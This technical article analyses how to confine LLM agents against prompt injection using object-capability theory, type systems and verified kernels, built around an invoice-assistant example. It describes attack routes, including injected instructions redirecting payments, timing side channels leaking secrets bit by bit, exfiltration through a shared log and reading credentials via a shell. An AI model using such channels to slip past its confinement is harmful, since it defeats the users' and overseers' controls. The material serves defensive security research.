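| Workspace | 53.8% | 50.5% | 81.4% | 52.9% |
| Slack | 48.6% | 40.0% | 68.6% | 47.6% |
| Travel | 1.4% | 64.3% | 74.3% | 68.6% |

Odersky and colleagues call TACIT and CaMeL comparable in usefulness, which is fair for banking. With o4-mini-high, however, TACIT's completion rate was 29 percentage points lower than CaMeL's on workspace tasks and 21 points lower on Slack tasks. With Gemini, CaMeL completed only 1.4 percent of travel tasks, an outlier in TACIT's favor.

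It is also hard to tell how much of the port's protection came from purity. Its instructions warn the agent that side effects inside a function passed to `map` run immediately, although a pure function shouldn't have any.

### What it costs to write Scala

Few programs use capture checking, so it is rare in models' training data. Odersky and colleagues tested whether this makes agents worse at ordinary work by running two benchmarks with normal tool calls and again with Scala programs.

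τ²-bench simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. They ran each task ten times and measured the share of tasks solved:

| Model | Airline, tool calls → Scala | Shop, tool calls → Scala |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% → 45.2% | 53.3% → 57.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% → 61.0% | 75.1% → 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% → 58.6% | 74.6% → 75.5% |

The gains of 0.8 to 3.7 points may come from the typed results and the compiler's error messages, which give the model clearer information than raw tool output. The gains don't show that an agent's authority can be narrowed without hurting performance, because the functions in this test take plain data and no visible capabilities. One function, for example, cancels a reservation by its number. The benchmark therefore mostly measures how well models write typed code.

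On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bugs from software projects, the agent needed TACIT's file and process functions. MiniMax M2.5 fixed 41.7 percent of the bugs with TACIT and 43.3 percent with normal tools, a difference of five bugs, which is too small to show that TACIT performs worse. Odersky and colleagues suspect that programming tasks rely on shell habits that fit the library less well.

On τ²-bench, between 0.32 and 7.93 percent of the code snippets had to be retried after a compiler error, depending on the model and the domain. The rate was highest for DeepSeek on the airline tasks. The snippets that had to be retried needed 1.06 to 1.39 retries on average. The recurring mistakes were simple ones, such as a value that might be null or a dollar sign that Scala read as the start of a variable name. Once warmed up, the compiler takes less than a second per snippet.

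Someone also has to write the library, which has about 1,000 lines of reusable code and a few hundred lines of typed functions for each τ²-bench domain. Writing the reusable code requires knowledge of capture checking, but the functions for a new domain mostly copy existing tool descriptions.

### What a well-typed program can still do

TACIT does not cover side channels. A pure function can't send data, but its running time can reveal a secret. An attacker who controls the model could write a function that loops for two seconds if a given bit of the secret is 1 and stops at once if it is 0, and then measure how long the answer takes. Each call leaks one bit. An eight-digit account number has about 27 bits, so 27 calls would reveal it.

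External commands are another gap because safe mode does not apply to programs that the agent starts. When the agent runs one, the guarantee depends on which commands are permitted.

The compiler also accepts programs that misuse the capabilities they hold. Odersky and colleagues don't aim to prevent mistakes by the model, but they argue that any harmful injection must either move private data to an unauthorised place or trigger something outside the agent's capabilities. The invoice example contradicts this. If the agent may pay suppliers and an injected line makes it pay the wrong one, no private data leaks and the agent uses only a capability it holds. `Classified` keeps secrets from the agent, but it doesn't stop unclassified text from influencing the agent's decisions.

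### What the proofs about capture checking cover

TACIT's guarantee depends on the compiler, the library, the runtime and the trusted model. So far, only the rules behind the compiler's capture checking have formal proofs, and those proofs cover calculi, small languages that model Scala's essential features. Researchers at EPFL, where TACIT was also developed, have checked the central proofs with Lean 4, which verifies every step.

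*What's in the Box* (Xu, Bračevac and colleagues, 2025) deals with capabilities inside containers, such as the list of file handles that the agent tried to return from its block. Capture checking treats the elements of a list as if they were in closed boxes. The list itself counts as pure, and a capability reappears in the capture set when code takes an element out. Under the older rules, code could not open a box whose capture set was unknown, which made many ordinary functions impossible to write. Earlier attempts to fix this in Scala had several soundness errors, so the compiler could accept programs it should have rejected.

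Xu and colleagues introduced a notation for the contents of a box and proved type soundness and scope safety for their new calculus, System Capless. Scope safety is the property that rules out the late file read. They wrote the proofs for System Capless in Lean, but proved the translation into it from programmers' notation only on paper. To test the rules in practice, they converted Scala's collections library, changing less than 5 percent of its lines.

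Pham, Bračevac and colleagues (2026), in *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)*, found a mistake in the type of `Try`, the class that TACIT uses to contain exceptions. `Try` runs a piece of code and stores either its result or its exception. The old type declared the stored value pure, but retrieving the result can throw the stored exception again, which requires its own capability. This isn't an attack on TACIT, but it shows that the type of even a basic library class can give too strong a guarantee.

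Their remedy sorts capabilities into a tree of categories, so that the new type can show that `Try` keeps only the control capabilities of the code it ran. Control capabilities let a program throw an exception or jump out of a block. Pham and colleagues proved that a well-typed program in their calculus never needs a control capability that is missing from its capture set. The theorem covers only runs that end and does not cover files or networks. With these categories and related library changes, the share of Scala's standard library that compiles under capture checking rose from 66.7 to 81.7 percent.

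*System Capybara* (Xu, Bračevac and colleagues, 2026) adds rules for mutable data. Safe mode needs these rules to reject the program that copies a secret into a variable. In the paper's core calculus, a capture set represents the memory locations that a piece of code may read, write or use up. The paper proves that a well-typed program accesses only the locations that its capture set authorises. It follows that code with read-only access changes nothing, that no program uses memory after releasing it, and that parallel parts of a program don't interfere with each other's data.

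None of these proofs covers safe mode as a whole. *First-Class Refinement Types for Scala* (2026) lists safe mode, which closes escape routes such as unchecked casts and reflection, as a separate extension alongside the rules for mutable data. Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that they still need an argument that safe mode delivers capability safety and local purity. That argument would also have to cover modules marked `@assumeSafe`, which the compiler does not check against the restrictions. Odersky and colleagues cite RustBelt, a project that proved a comparable boundary between safe and unsafe code sound for Rust, as evidence that such an argument is possible in principle.

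## What the graph of references proves about confinement

The proofs about capture checking depend on the details of Scala's types. A much shorter proof covers every system that follows the object-capability rules, in any programming language. It treats the system as a graph in which each object is a node and each reference is an edge from its holder to the object it refers to. Miller and Shapiro also use this graph as the access graph, because an object can act on another only by sending a message along an edge.

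### Two groups with no reference between them

Suppose the objects start out in two groups, and no object in either group holds a reference to an object in the other. Anything created later counts as a member of its creator's group. Then no reference ever links the two groups. The proof is an induction over the steps the system can take:

1. At the start, the claim holds by assumption.
2. If an object x creates an object y, then y joins x's group. The new reference from x to y stays inside that group. So do y's initial references, because x can only give y references that x already held.
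3. If x sends y a message that contains a reference to z, then x held references to both y and z. All three are in the same group, so y's new reference to z stays inside it.
4. If an object drops a reference, the graph only loses an edge.

These steps cover all four ways to acquire a reference, and none of them creates a link between the groups. Messages travel only along references, so no data passes between the groups either.

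The direction of the edges gives no extra protection. Two objects without references to each other can still become connected if a third object holds references to both, because it can pass one of them a reference to the other. To find everything an object might ever affect, one has to follow the edges both forwards and backwards.

The proof allows every object to send any message it can, in any order. An assistant that obeys an injected instruction therefore only takes steps that the proof already covers, and the result would be the same if the attacker had written the assistant's whole program. Miller and Shapiro call this result an arrangement-only bound because it follows from the arrangement of references alone. The bound can show that a leak is impossible, but not that one will happen.

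The graph leaves out the host because the host holds every reference and, as an ordinary object, would connect every object to every other. Miller and Shapiro separate the base system, which enforces the rules, from the programs that run on it, and the proof covers only the programs. The host is part of the trusted computing base, and a bug in its tables of references can invalidate the result.

### The invoice task with and without a shared log

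Take the invoice assistant and the agent that researches suppliers, and for now count each tool as one indivisible node:

```
invoice assistant -> invoice reader
                  -> adding tool
                  -> accountant mail

supplier agent    -> page fetcher (one supplier's site)
                  -> notes
```

No edge links the two halves, so the assistant can cause only what its three tools can do. If a developer then adds a debugging log that both agents can read and write, the graph gains an edge from each agent to the log, and these edges join the two halves into a single group.

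| Effect | Two separate groups | With the shared log |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant mails the accountant | possible | possible |
| The supplier agent learns what other suppliers charge | impossible | possible |
| Invoice text reaches the supplier's website | impossible | possible |
| Text from the supplier agent reaches the accountant | impossible | possible |
| Either agent mails a stranger | impossible | impossible |
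| Either agent reads the payroll | impossible | impossible |

Although the log can't send anything anywhere, the assistant can copy an invoice into it, and the supplier agent can then request a page from the supplier's site with the invoice text in the page's address. Restricting the log to plain text would stop the agents from exchanging references, but it wouldn't prevent any of the effects in the table, because they need only text. Two separate logs would have kept the two groups unconnected.

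The graph ends at the tools. The supplier whose site the agent visits also writes invoices, so text can travel from the supplier agent to the website and return to the assistant in next month's invoice. This route can carry instructions but not references. Miller and Shapiro call the objects at the graph's boundary devices, and their model doesn't describe how devices are connected outside it.

### Why the rules for passing on rights matter

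The induction works because an object can pass a reference only to something it can already reach. Access-matrix systems often have no such requirement. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, model such a system as a matrix with a finite list of commands. Each command tests for rights in certain cells and then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. One of their examples lets the owner of a file share it:

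```
command CONFER_read(owner, friend, file)
    if own in (owner, file)
    then enter read into (friend, file)
end
```

The owner needs no connection to the friend, so two unconnected groups of subjects can become linked at any time.

The safety question for such a system is whether some sequence of commands can put a given right into a cell that did not contain it. The matrix should exclude trusted subjects, since an owner who can share a file would otherwise make the answer trivially yes.

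Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer the safety question for every set of commands and every starting matrix. Their proof uses an access matrix to simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Each cell of the machine's tape becomes a subject, which owns the subject for the next cell and holds a right to itself that represents the symbol in its cell. The subject for the cell being read also holds a right that represents the machine's current state. Each move of the machine becomes a command that replaces the old symbol and state with new ones, and creates another subject if the machine moves past the end of the tape. The right for the final state appears in the matrix exactly when the machine reaches that state, and no algorithm can decide for all machines whether that happens. Even for one particular fixed list of commands, no algorithm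 can decide the safety of every starting matrix.

Safety is undecidable in general but decidable for some restricted systems. Miller and Shapiro call the common belief that nobody can ever decide it a misunderstanding. Harrison and colleagues themselves give an algorithm for systems in which each command performs a single operation. In such a system, a shortest leak deletes nothing and creates at most one subject. With *g* rights and a matrix of *s* subjects and *o* objects, it needs at most *g*(*s* + 1)(*o* + 1) + 1 commands before the leaking one, so an algorithm can check all the possibilities. These systems are too restricted to be realistic, because a single command can't both create a file and record its owner. Safety is also decidable in systems with no commands that create subjects or objects, but deciding it for all such systems probably takes exponential time.

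Other researchers fixed the rules instead of asking about all possible rules. In the take-grant model, the edges of a graph carry rights, and two of these rights control how the others spread. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, lists four rules:

- Take: if x has the take right over y, x may copy any right that y holds.
- Grant: if x has the grant right over y, x may give y any right that x holds.
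- Create: x may create a new node and give itself any rights over it.
- Remove: x may give up rights that it holds.

If all nodes are active subjects, p can obtain a right to q exactly when some subject has that right and a chain of take and grant edges, pointing in either direction, connects p to that subject. An algorithm can check this in time proportional to the size of the graph (Lipton and Snyder, 1977, *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*). Passive objects such as files complicate the condition because the direction of some edges then matters, but the check still takes linear time.

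An example from Snyder shows why direction doesn't matter between active subjects. Suppose the supplier agent can grant rights to the assistant but can't take any from it, and the assistant has a right to the invoice folder. If the two cooperate, the supplier agent can still get that right:

1. The supplier agent creates a box, with the rights to take from it and grant to it.
2. It grants the assistant the right to grant to the box.
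3. The assistant grants its right to the folder to the box.
4. The supplier agent takes that right from the box.

Snyder also calculates the smallest number of subjects that must act for a given transfer to happen. Here it is two, so an attacker would have to mislead both agents.

The object-capability model has no equivalent of the take rule between active objects, so nobody can extract a reference from an object whose code does not hand it over. In a take-grant system, by contrast, a subject that can obtain the take right over an owner can steal a right that the owner refuses to grant.

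### Lampson's confinement problem

In these models, something leaks when a right or a reference moves. Data can also leak without either. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asks how a customer can run somebody else's program on private data and prevent the program from passing the data to its owner. He calls this the confinement problem and sorts the possible leaks into three kinds of channel:

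| Channel | Lampson's example | For the invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Storage, which the program can write and an outsider can read | a file in the owner's directory | the shared log |
| Legitimate, an output the program is meant to produce | the bill for the service | the mail to the accountant |
| Covert, an effect that nobody intended to carry information | the load on the machine | the time between tool calls |

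Storage channels can be hard to recognise. In one of Lampson's examples, the system refuses to open a file for writing while another program has it open for reading. A program that may only read the file can then send a 1 by keeping it open and a 0 by closing it, and an outsider reads the bit by trying to open the file for writing. The system can close this channel by copying the file for the reader when somebody else wants to write. Lampson sees no rigorous way to find every such channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

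A confined program must also not remember anything from one call to the next, or it could collect one customer's data and give it to the program's owner on a later call. An agent that keeps notes between tasks breaks this rule. If the assistant saves an invoice in its notes and later works for somebody else, the notes are a storage channel even though no other program can open them.

Forbidding the program to call any other program would close most channels, but few useful programs could run that way. Lampson instead lets a confined program call others if they are confined too or if the customer trusts them not to leak. The customer has to determine what goes into the legitimate and covert channels. For example, the customer would work out the bill in advance, and the operating system would slow the program to a rate the customer had chosen.

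This can take a lot of resources, and a customer who can accept a small leak may prefer to limit how much each channel carries. Lampson estimates that a fixed format can reduce a bill to a few bits or tens of bits. If the accountant's mail object accepts only totals below one million, each mail can carry about 27 bits, which is in the same range. The limit applies to each bill or mail, so a monthly task can leak that much every month.

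The access graph includes a storage channel only if someone has drawn the store as a node, and developers easily forget things like file locks. The graph omits all covert channels because Miller and Shapiro model only communication that the system's rules provide for.

### Boebert's objection and the data diode

In 1984, Boebert argued that an ordinary capability machine cannot enforce a standard military rule, the \*-property. The rule allows people and programs to send information to those with a higher clearance, but not to those with a lower one.

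His attack uses the permitted direction to open the forbidden one. Suppose Q has a secret clearance, Bond has a top-secret clearance, and Q may send messages to Bond. Q sends Bond a capability to write to a file that Q can read, so Bond can write top-secret material into it. The arrangement-only bound can't rule this out, because Q and Bond are connected through the channel.

Miller and Shapiro reply with a channel that carries data but no capabilities. In simplified form:

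```
makeDiode():
    value = 0
    write(n):
        if n is not a plain integer: fail
        value = n
    read():
        return value
    return write, read
```

Q gets `write` and Bond gets `read`. Q can send integers to Bond, but `write` rejects capabilities, and Q can't read back the numbers it writes. Dennis and Van Horn's 1966 design already had every feature this requires.

The diode works only if the system can tell data from capabilities. If a capability is just a secret string, Q can encode it as a series of integers and send it through the diode. The distinction also matters for covert channels, as Shapiro (2005) explained on a public mailing list. A program can leak a secret string by varying its running time, but this doesn't work for a protected capability, because the program never holds it as data and a receiver couldn't turn the bits into a capability. A web key in a model's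 context is a string, so it can leak in either way.

Boebert's claim lasted longer than his argument justified. Kain and Landwehr repeated it in 1987 but, according to Miller and Shapiro, supported it only by citing and summarising Boebert's paper. Boebert himself called that paper "no more than an offhand remark" in 2003. Karger wrote in 1988 that capability systems have a "fundamental inability" to solve the confinement problem, but Miller and colleagues point out that he also noted in the same work that the operating system KeyKOS solves it.

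A diode would also improve the shared log. If the supplier agent can only write to it and the assistant can only read from it, the invoices no longer reach the supplier agent. The `write` function must not return anything that depends on what the assistant does, such as whether the log has been emptied, because that would give the assistant a small channel back to the supplier agent. If the log carries text instead of integers, an instruction from the supplier's website can still reach the assistant.

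### Testing a program before it runs

A customer often wants to confine a program whose code is secret or too long to read. Miller and Shapiro compare this to buying a pocket calculator from an untrusted manufacturer. The buyer can't tell whether the calculator's sums are right, but can see that no wires come out of it.

In the software version, the manufacturer, Max, puts his code in a factory that contains only code and no capabilities. The customer, Cassie, checks that the object is such a factory, then starts an instance and supplies all of its initial references herself. She knows without reading Max's code that the instance can reach only what she gave it.

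This doesn't work for a program that is already running. If Max offers the calculator on his website, Cassie can't know what else it is connected to. A remote MCP server has the same problem, and so does a language model that runs on its provider's machines. The provider receives the whole conversation, including the invoices, however carefully the host arranges its own references.

EROS, the successor to KeyKOS, relaxes Max's restriction, because many programs need some references of their own, for example to a library of shared code. A system program called the constructor tests whether these references could let the new program send anything out. It accepts a read-only reference if everything the program can fetch through it is also read-only. It also accepts a reference to another constructor whose programs pass the same test. References that the customer supplies are exempt, because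 the customer has chosen to allow them.

A plain read-only reference would not be enough, because if it leads to a container that holds a read-write reference, the program could fetch that reference and write through it. The read-only folder in E had the same weakness when its `read` method returned the file object. EROS prevents this with weak capabilities. Any capability a program reads through a weak capability becomes read-only and weak itself (Heiser, course notes, 2002).

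The constructor checks each reference once, when the program's supplier builds the constructor, and the customer only has to ask for the stored answer. The test is conservative, so it also rejects a program that holds a leaky reference but never uses it. According to Shapiro, nearly all programs in EROS are confined, so this strictness seems to have caused few problems in practice.

The test checks only a program's initial state, but the program could acquire new references as it runs. Shapiro and Weber (2000), in *Verifying the EROS Confinement Mechanism*, proved that the initial test is sufficient. In their formal model of EROS and similar systems, a program that passes can affect the outside only through capabilities its customer authorised, whatever its code does. The proof is structured like the induction over the access graph, but it also has to handle weak capabilities and the system's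 other operations. It covers the model, not the kernel's code, which Shapiro (2004) said in a talk was unverified and would remain so.

A host could run a similar test on a WebAssembly tool from a stranger, because the tool's imports and preopened folders are fixed before it starts. A tool that has one read-only folder and no way to send data elsewhere can return text only to the host.

### The bound when the tools are opened up

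So far each of the assistant's tools has counted as one indivisible node. In fact, the accountant mail is an object that holds a reference to the user's whole mail service, and the invoice reader holds the full folder. With these references drawn in, the graph looks like this:

```
invoice assistant -> invoice reader  -> invoice folder (read, write, delete)
                  -> adding tool
                  -> accountant mail -> mail service -> any address
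```

The assistant is now connected to everyone with a mail address. The arrangement-only bound has to allow for the possibility that the accountant mail hands over the mail service, though its code was written to prevent exactly that. To get a useful answer, someone has to take the code of the two wrappers into account:

| | From the references alone | With the wrappers' code |
|---|---|---|
| Mail | any text to any address, any number of times | one text of at most 200 characters to the accountant |
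| Invoices | read, change and delete | read |

Miller and Shapiro call the tighter result a partially behavioural bound. It relies on the known behaviour of some objects, here the two wrappers, and still treats the assistant as if an attacker controlled it. Removing trusted subjects before testing for leaks, as Harrison and colleagues advise, doesn't help with wrappers. With the accountant mail removed, the graph implies that the assistant can't mail anyone, which is also wrong.

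Drossopoulou and colleagues later put these distinctions into formal definitions, which Koepe summarises. For permissions, they define four sets of objects:

- Current: what an object can use now.
- Eventual: what it can come to use when the actual program runs.
- Behavioural: what it could come to use under a given description of the program's behaviour.
- Maximal: what it could come to use under the rules about references alone.

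If the program matches its description, each set contains the one before it:

current ⊆ eventual ⊆ behavioural ⊆ maximal

They define four kinds of authority in the same way, but count only objects that a call could change. A program that only learns something from an object has no authority over it by this definition, so these sets can't show whether the invoices leak.

If a bug makes the code differ from its description, the eventual set may go beyond the behavioural one, but it still can't go beyond the maximal one. Suppose a bug in the accountant mail lets the assistant choose the recipient. The tight bound on mail is then wrong, and the assistant can send invoices to strangers. It still can't read the payroll, because no chain of references connects it to the payroll folder.

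Working out a behavioural bound by hand is practical for two short wrappers but not for a large system. Spiessens and Van Roy present a formal model in which programmers describe how each object passes on information and authority. One class of these models makes it practical to calculate a safe approximation of how far both can spread. Programmers can also use the model to derive the restrictions that a particular object's behaviour must meet from a policy for the whole system.

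The host can also make security depend less on the wrapper's code. If the accountant-mail wrapper holds a reference to an account that can only send mail within the firm, a bug that lets the assistant choose the recipient exposes the invoices to colleagues, but not to the stranger who wrote the injected line.

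## Proofs about wrappers and enforcers that face unknown code

The tighter bound on the invoice assistant holds only if the accountant mail behaves as described. Programmers usually prove such claims from the code of everything involved, but here the caller is a language model, whose behaviour nobody can specify. They can still prove that a piece of trusted code is robustly safe, meaning that its invariants (statements that must stay true throughout a run) hold no matter what program has a reference to it.

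*Robust Safety for Move* (2021) defines the property for Move, a programming language for blockchain contracts. In words, the definition is roughly this:

```
for every attacker A:
    if    A is a valid attacker,
    and   the invariants concern the trusted code,
    and   the trusted code is verified and encapsulated,
    then  no run of A with the trusted code breaks an invariant
```

The definition covers every valid attacker, so nobody has to guess what a real one would try. But the theorem doesn't cover an attacker who can do something the definition rules out, such as writing directly to the trusted code's memory.

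### The agent as unknown code

A theorem that holds for every possible caller covers a model that follows an injected instruction, because some ordinary program could make the same tool calls in the same order. The proof about the access graph covers such a model too.

This works only if the agent acts solely through the interface in the proof. For objects, *Reasoning about External Calls* (Drossopoulou, Mackay and colleagues, 2025) requires that unknown code reach the trusted code only through its public methods, and that either the programming language or the underlying platform guarantee this. If the host also gives the agent a shell under the user's account, the agent may be able to read the mail password from a settings file and send mail without the mail object. The proof about the mail object would still be correct, but it would no longer cover all the mail the agent can send. The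 agent could also persuade Ana to send a message herself, which no interface between programs prevents.

### Why the accountant gets at most one mail

In the mail object from the invoice task, `send` checks the text and the variable `open`, then sets `open` to false before calling the mail service.

Let *n* be the number of messages the object has passed to the mail service, and let *o* be 1 while `open` is true and 0 afterwards. The invariant is

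*n* + *o* ≤ 1

and the proof checks it at every step that could change either number:

1. At the start, *n* = 0 and *o* = 1, so the sum is 1.
2. A call to `send` that fails one of the checks changes nothing.
3. A call that passes both checks found `open` true, so *o* was 1 and *n* was 0. Setting `open` to false lowers the sum to 0, and sending the message raises it to 1.
4. A call to `close` sets *o* to 0, which can't raise the sum.
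5. Nothing else can change *n* or *o*, because only these two methods can access `open` and the object's reference to the mail service.

Since *o* is never negative, *n* can never exceed 1.

The caller may do anything its references allow. It can call `send` a million times, pass it to other programs, or give it an object disguised as a string. But the caller can't get a reference to the mail service from the wrapper, because `send` returns only "sent" or an error. The proof covers only messages sent through this object, so a second route to the mail service would need its own limit.

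The order of the two actions in step 3 matters. If `send` called the mail service before setting `open` to false, *n* and *o* would both be 1 during the call. If the mail service then notified the assistant of the delivery before returning, the assistant could call `send` again and a second message would go out.

Step 3 also assumes that no other call runs between the check and the change to `open`. E guarantees this by finishing one message before it starts the next. In a multithreaded host, the code has to check and change `open` in one indivisible operation.

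### Authority safety in JavaScript

Step 5 relies on the programming language to keep the wrapper's variables private, and languages can fail at this. *Object Capabilities and Isolation of Untrusted Web Applications* (Maffeis, Mitchell and Taly, 2010) examined two subsets of JavaScript that were meant to confine third-party code on web pages.

Yahoo!'s ADsafe had a function that refused to create script elements. It converted its argument to text once for the check and again to create the element, so an attacker could supply an object that produced "div" the first time and "script" the second. The mail object's check for a plain string prevents this attack. In Facebook's FBJS, two applications could exchange messages by attaching them to the built-in function `toString`, which all applications shared.

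Maffeis and colleagues call a language authority-safe if pieces of code with disjoint authority can't interfere with each other, and running code never has more authority than it started with, received from other code, or gained over resources it created. They proved that authority safety is enough to isolate components from each other, and that every capability-safe language is authority-safe. They also proved that a subset of JavaScript based on Google's Caja is capability-safe, and that a more expressive subset, which doesn't follow the object-capability model, is authority-safe.

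Their proofs assume that components run one after another and that each program has only one possible run from a given state, so they don't cover agents that work in parallel. Isolation is also the wrong goal for the mail object, since the assistant is supposed to use it.

### Values that are safe to share

Devriese (2016), in *Reasoning about Object Capabilities using Logical Relations and Effect Parametricity*, told a mailing list on capabilities that limits based only on the connections between objects are "fundamentally insufficient" for reasoning about object-capability code. With Birkedal and Piessens, he proposed using a logical relation instead. In simplified form, a logical relation of this kind defines which values are safe to give to unknown code:

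- Plain data is safe.
- A function is safe if, for all safe arguments, it keeps every invariant and returns only safe values.
- A shared variable is safe if it holds only safe values and no invariant forbids others to write safe values to it.

A general theorem then shows that any program in the language is safe if it starts with only safe values. A programmer has to prove by hand only that the known code is safe, because the theorem covers the unknown code. `send` meets the definition, but the user's whole mail service doesn't, because anyone who held it could send a second message.

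Swasey, Garg and Dreyer (2017), in *Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns*, argue that Devriese's method handles only simple patterns and offers no reusable specification of what a pattern does. They built a program logic, a set of rules for proving statements about code, in which programmers can prove such a specification once and use it in many programs. A value is "low" in this logic if no code can extract a direct reference to private state from it. The specification of a read-only wrapper is short:

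```
if    reading r always yields a low value,
then  readonly(r) is a low value
```

The read-only invoice folder meets this condition because its `read` method returns text and not the file object.

In one example, trusted code creates a variable that contains 2, gives out a read-only wrapper for it, and checks with an assertion that it still contains 2. A failed assertion permanently changes a marker in the machine's state from OK to Fail. The theorem guarantees that the marker stays at OK if the verified code gives out only low values and the surrounding program contains no assertions of its own. Assertions are excluded there because an attacker could assert something false.

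Swasey and colleagues proved specifications for sealers, caretakers and membranes, and checked all of their results with the proof assistant Coq. The proofs cover a small language with functions, mutable variables and threads, so they don't automatically apply to a membrane written in JavaScript.

Robust safety also doesn't guarantee that the accountant ever gets the mail, because the surrounding program may crash or run forever. And the limit of one message doesn't restrict what that message reveals. To prove that nothing confidential leaks, one has to compare runs with different secrets and show that an outsider can't tell them apart.

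### Attacks that combine several methods

A proof about each method alone can miss an attack that uses two. *Necessity Specifications for Robustness* (Mackay, Drossopoulou and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank account whose `transfer` method requires a password, which here is an unforgeable object. If the account also has a method that lets anyone set a new password, an attacker can set one and then transfer the money. `transfer` still meets its specification, and no single step lowers the balance without the correct password.

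Mackay and colleagues exclude this with a condition on everything that can happen later:

```
from    a.balance = b
to      a.balance < b
onlyIf  some external object has access to a.password
```

The balance can fall in the future only if some object outside the bank's code has access to the password now. The account with the unsafe method violates this. In general, `from A to B onlyIf C` means that for every piece of outside code, if A holds and C doesn't, B doesn't hold after the code has run:

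∀ *code*. {A ∧ ¬C} *code* {¬B}

If only the bank's own methods can change the balance, it is enough to examine each method and then prove what any sequence of calls can do, without checking infinitely many programs one by one. Coq checked both the rules for such proofs and the proof for a safe version of the account.

The accountant mail could develop the same fault. If a developer adds a `setAccountant` method so the office can change firms, and the assistant can call it, the assistant can send the invoices to anyone. Adding a method can therefore invalidate a proof even if none of the old code changes.

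The logic of Mackay and colleagues doesn't allow verified code to call unknown code, although hosts do this whenever they use somebody else's tool. In the example that Drossopoulou and colleagues use, a shop asks an unknown buyer to pay and passes the buyer a reference to the shop's account:

```
buyer.pay(this.account, price)
```

The shop doesn't know what `pay` will do. Anyone can pay into the account, but withdrawing money requires a key. If the buyer has no way to get the key before the call, and the shop's code never gives it out, the call can't lower the balance. The buyer may still not pay, so the shop checks the balance before it sends the goods.

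Somebody has to hold the key for the money to be usable, so the guarantee covers only the objects that the current call can reach, and only until the call returns. Drossopoulou and colleagues proved that their logic is sound, and Coq checked the proof for the shop. They assume a language like Joe-E in which only one thing happens at a time.

### Proofs about kernels and runtimes

All of these proofs assume that something keeps unknown code inside the interface. *System M* (2015), a program logic for programs that run an adversary's code, makes this assumption explicit. One of its rules allows conclusions about unseen code based on assumptions about the code's sandbox. Researchers have proved such assumptions for some kernels and runtimes.

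seL4 is a small operating-system kernel that controls access to memory and communication with capabilities. Its developers proved, with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, that its C code behaves only as an abstract specification allows. They then proved two security theorems:

- Integrity: when the kernel acts for a process, it changes only what the access policy lets that process change.
- Information flow: what one part of the system can learn doesn't depend on parts that the policy forbids to send it information.

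Both theorems assume that the starting distribution of capabilities matches the policy, that the processor behaves as modelled, that the code that starts the system is correct, and that no device writes to memory by bypassing the kernel. For some processors, a separate check compares the compiled kernel with its C code, so users don't have to trust the compiler. The information-flow theorem also requires a fixed schedule and doesn't cover timing channels.

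WaVe (2023) is a WASI runtime written in Rust. Its developers used an automatic verifier to prove that a module's calls to the runtime preserve memory isolation and that the runtime controls the module's access to files and the network. The proof assumes that the verifier, the Rust compiler and the operating system are correct, and that the module's compiled code stays within its own memory.

WaVe's proof doesn't cover Wasmtime, which Microsoft's Wassette uses to run agent tools. The Wasmtime bug that let a component empty a read-only file shows why such proofs are useful. However, a proof would rule out this kind of error only if its policy distinguishes reading from writing. Drossopoulou and colleagues also mention Rao and colleagues' proof that hostile code can affect another WebAssembly module only through the functions that module exports.

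### Capability hardware: Cerise, Griotte and Cerisier

CHERI, a family of processor designs, puts the checks into hardware. Programs access memory through capabilities, which the processor prevents them from forging. Cerise is a simplified model of such a processor. Each capability has four parts (*p*, *b*, *e*, *a*), where *p* is the permission, *b* and *e* mark the start and end of a region, and *a* is the current address. An instruction can read memory through a capability only if *p* allows reading and *b* ≤ *a* < *e*.

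The main theorem about Cerise is a contract for arbitrary machine code. *Cerisier* (Rousseau, Carnier and colleagues, 2026) says the contract guarantees that code never exceeds the authority of the capabilities it can reach and never breaks registered invariants. Rocq, the current version of Coq, checked the proof. The contract holds regardless of the original programming language, so it would also apply to a tool compiled from C. The theorem is about a model, so it applies to a real chip only if the chip behaves like the model.

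Rousseau, Georges and colleagues (2026), in *Griotte*, extend this approach to a small operating system. They model CHERIoT, a processor and operating system for embedded devices, which divides software into compartments. A compartment can call another only through a privileged program called the switcher. In one example, a trusted compartment K works with two unknown compartments, B and C:

1. K sets variables `b` and `c` to 0 and calls B with access to `b`.
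2. When B returns, `c` is still 0.
3. K sets `b` to 42 and calls C with access to `c`.
4. When C returns, `b` is still 42.

The last step works because B and C can't call each other. Otherwise B could have passed its access to `b` on to C.

K can also lend a capability for a single call. The processor lets the borrower store it only in registers or on the stack (the memory for unfinished calls), and the switcher clears both, so the borrower has no copy left after the call.

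The theorem guarantees that if the system starts correctly and the trusted code passes its proof, none of that code's assertions fails. Rocq checked the whole proof, including the part about the switcher's roughly 150 lines of assembly code. Rousseau and colleagues trust the loader, which sets up the compartments, and leave out CHERIoT's scheduler and memory allocator. Their machine has one core and no interrupts. They prove that unknown code can't corrupt data, but not that it can't learn secrets.

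Other researchers have worked with full models of CHERI instruction sets. For Arm's experimental Morello design, they proved that code can't increase its authority over memory, and later proved a stronger property like the one for Cerise. These proofs don't cover lending capabilities for one call.

Cerisier adds attestation to Cerise. Attestation lets the hardware certify which code is running in a protected area called an enclave. Suppose the host needs a result from an enclave but can communicate with the enclave only through an untrusted program. The host accepts the result only if the certificate matches the expected enclave code. If that code has been proved to return only correct results, any result the host accepts is correct, whatever the untrusted program does.

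The theorem covers only programs on the same machine, so it doesn't settle whether a host can trust a remote MCP server. Attestation over a network also needs signatures that the remote party can check. A certificate for a hosted language model could at most identify the model and the software that runs it, because nobody has a proof that the model's answers are correct.

### What the invoice assistant has to trust

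Suppose the office runs its host in Python on Linux. The invoice reader is a component on Wasmtime, the mail object is Python code, and the language model runs on its provider's machines. To guarantee that the assistant sends at most one message, and only to the accountant, all of these parts must work:

| Part | What it must do | Existing proof |
|---|---|---|
| Mail object | pass on one short text, to the right address | methods exist, but someone must apply them to this code |
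| Host's dispatcher | match each call to the right agent and its references | **none known** |
| Grant | contain no second route to the mail service | checkable against a written policy, but not against what the user meant |
| Python and its libraries | run the host's code correctly | **none known** for the whole system |
| Wasmtime | keep the invoice reader inside its sandbox | partial; WaVe's proof covers a different runtime |
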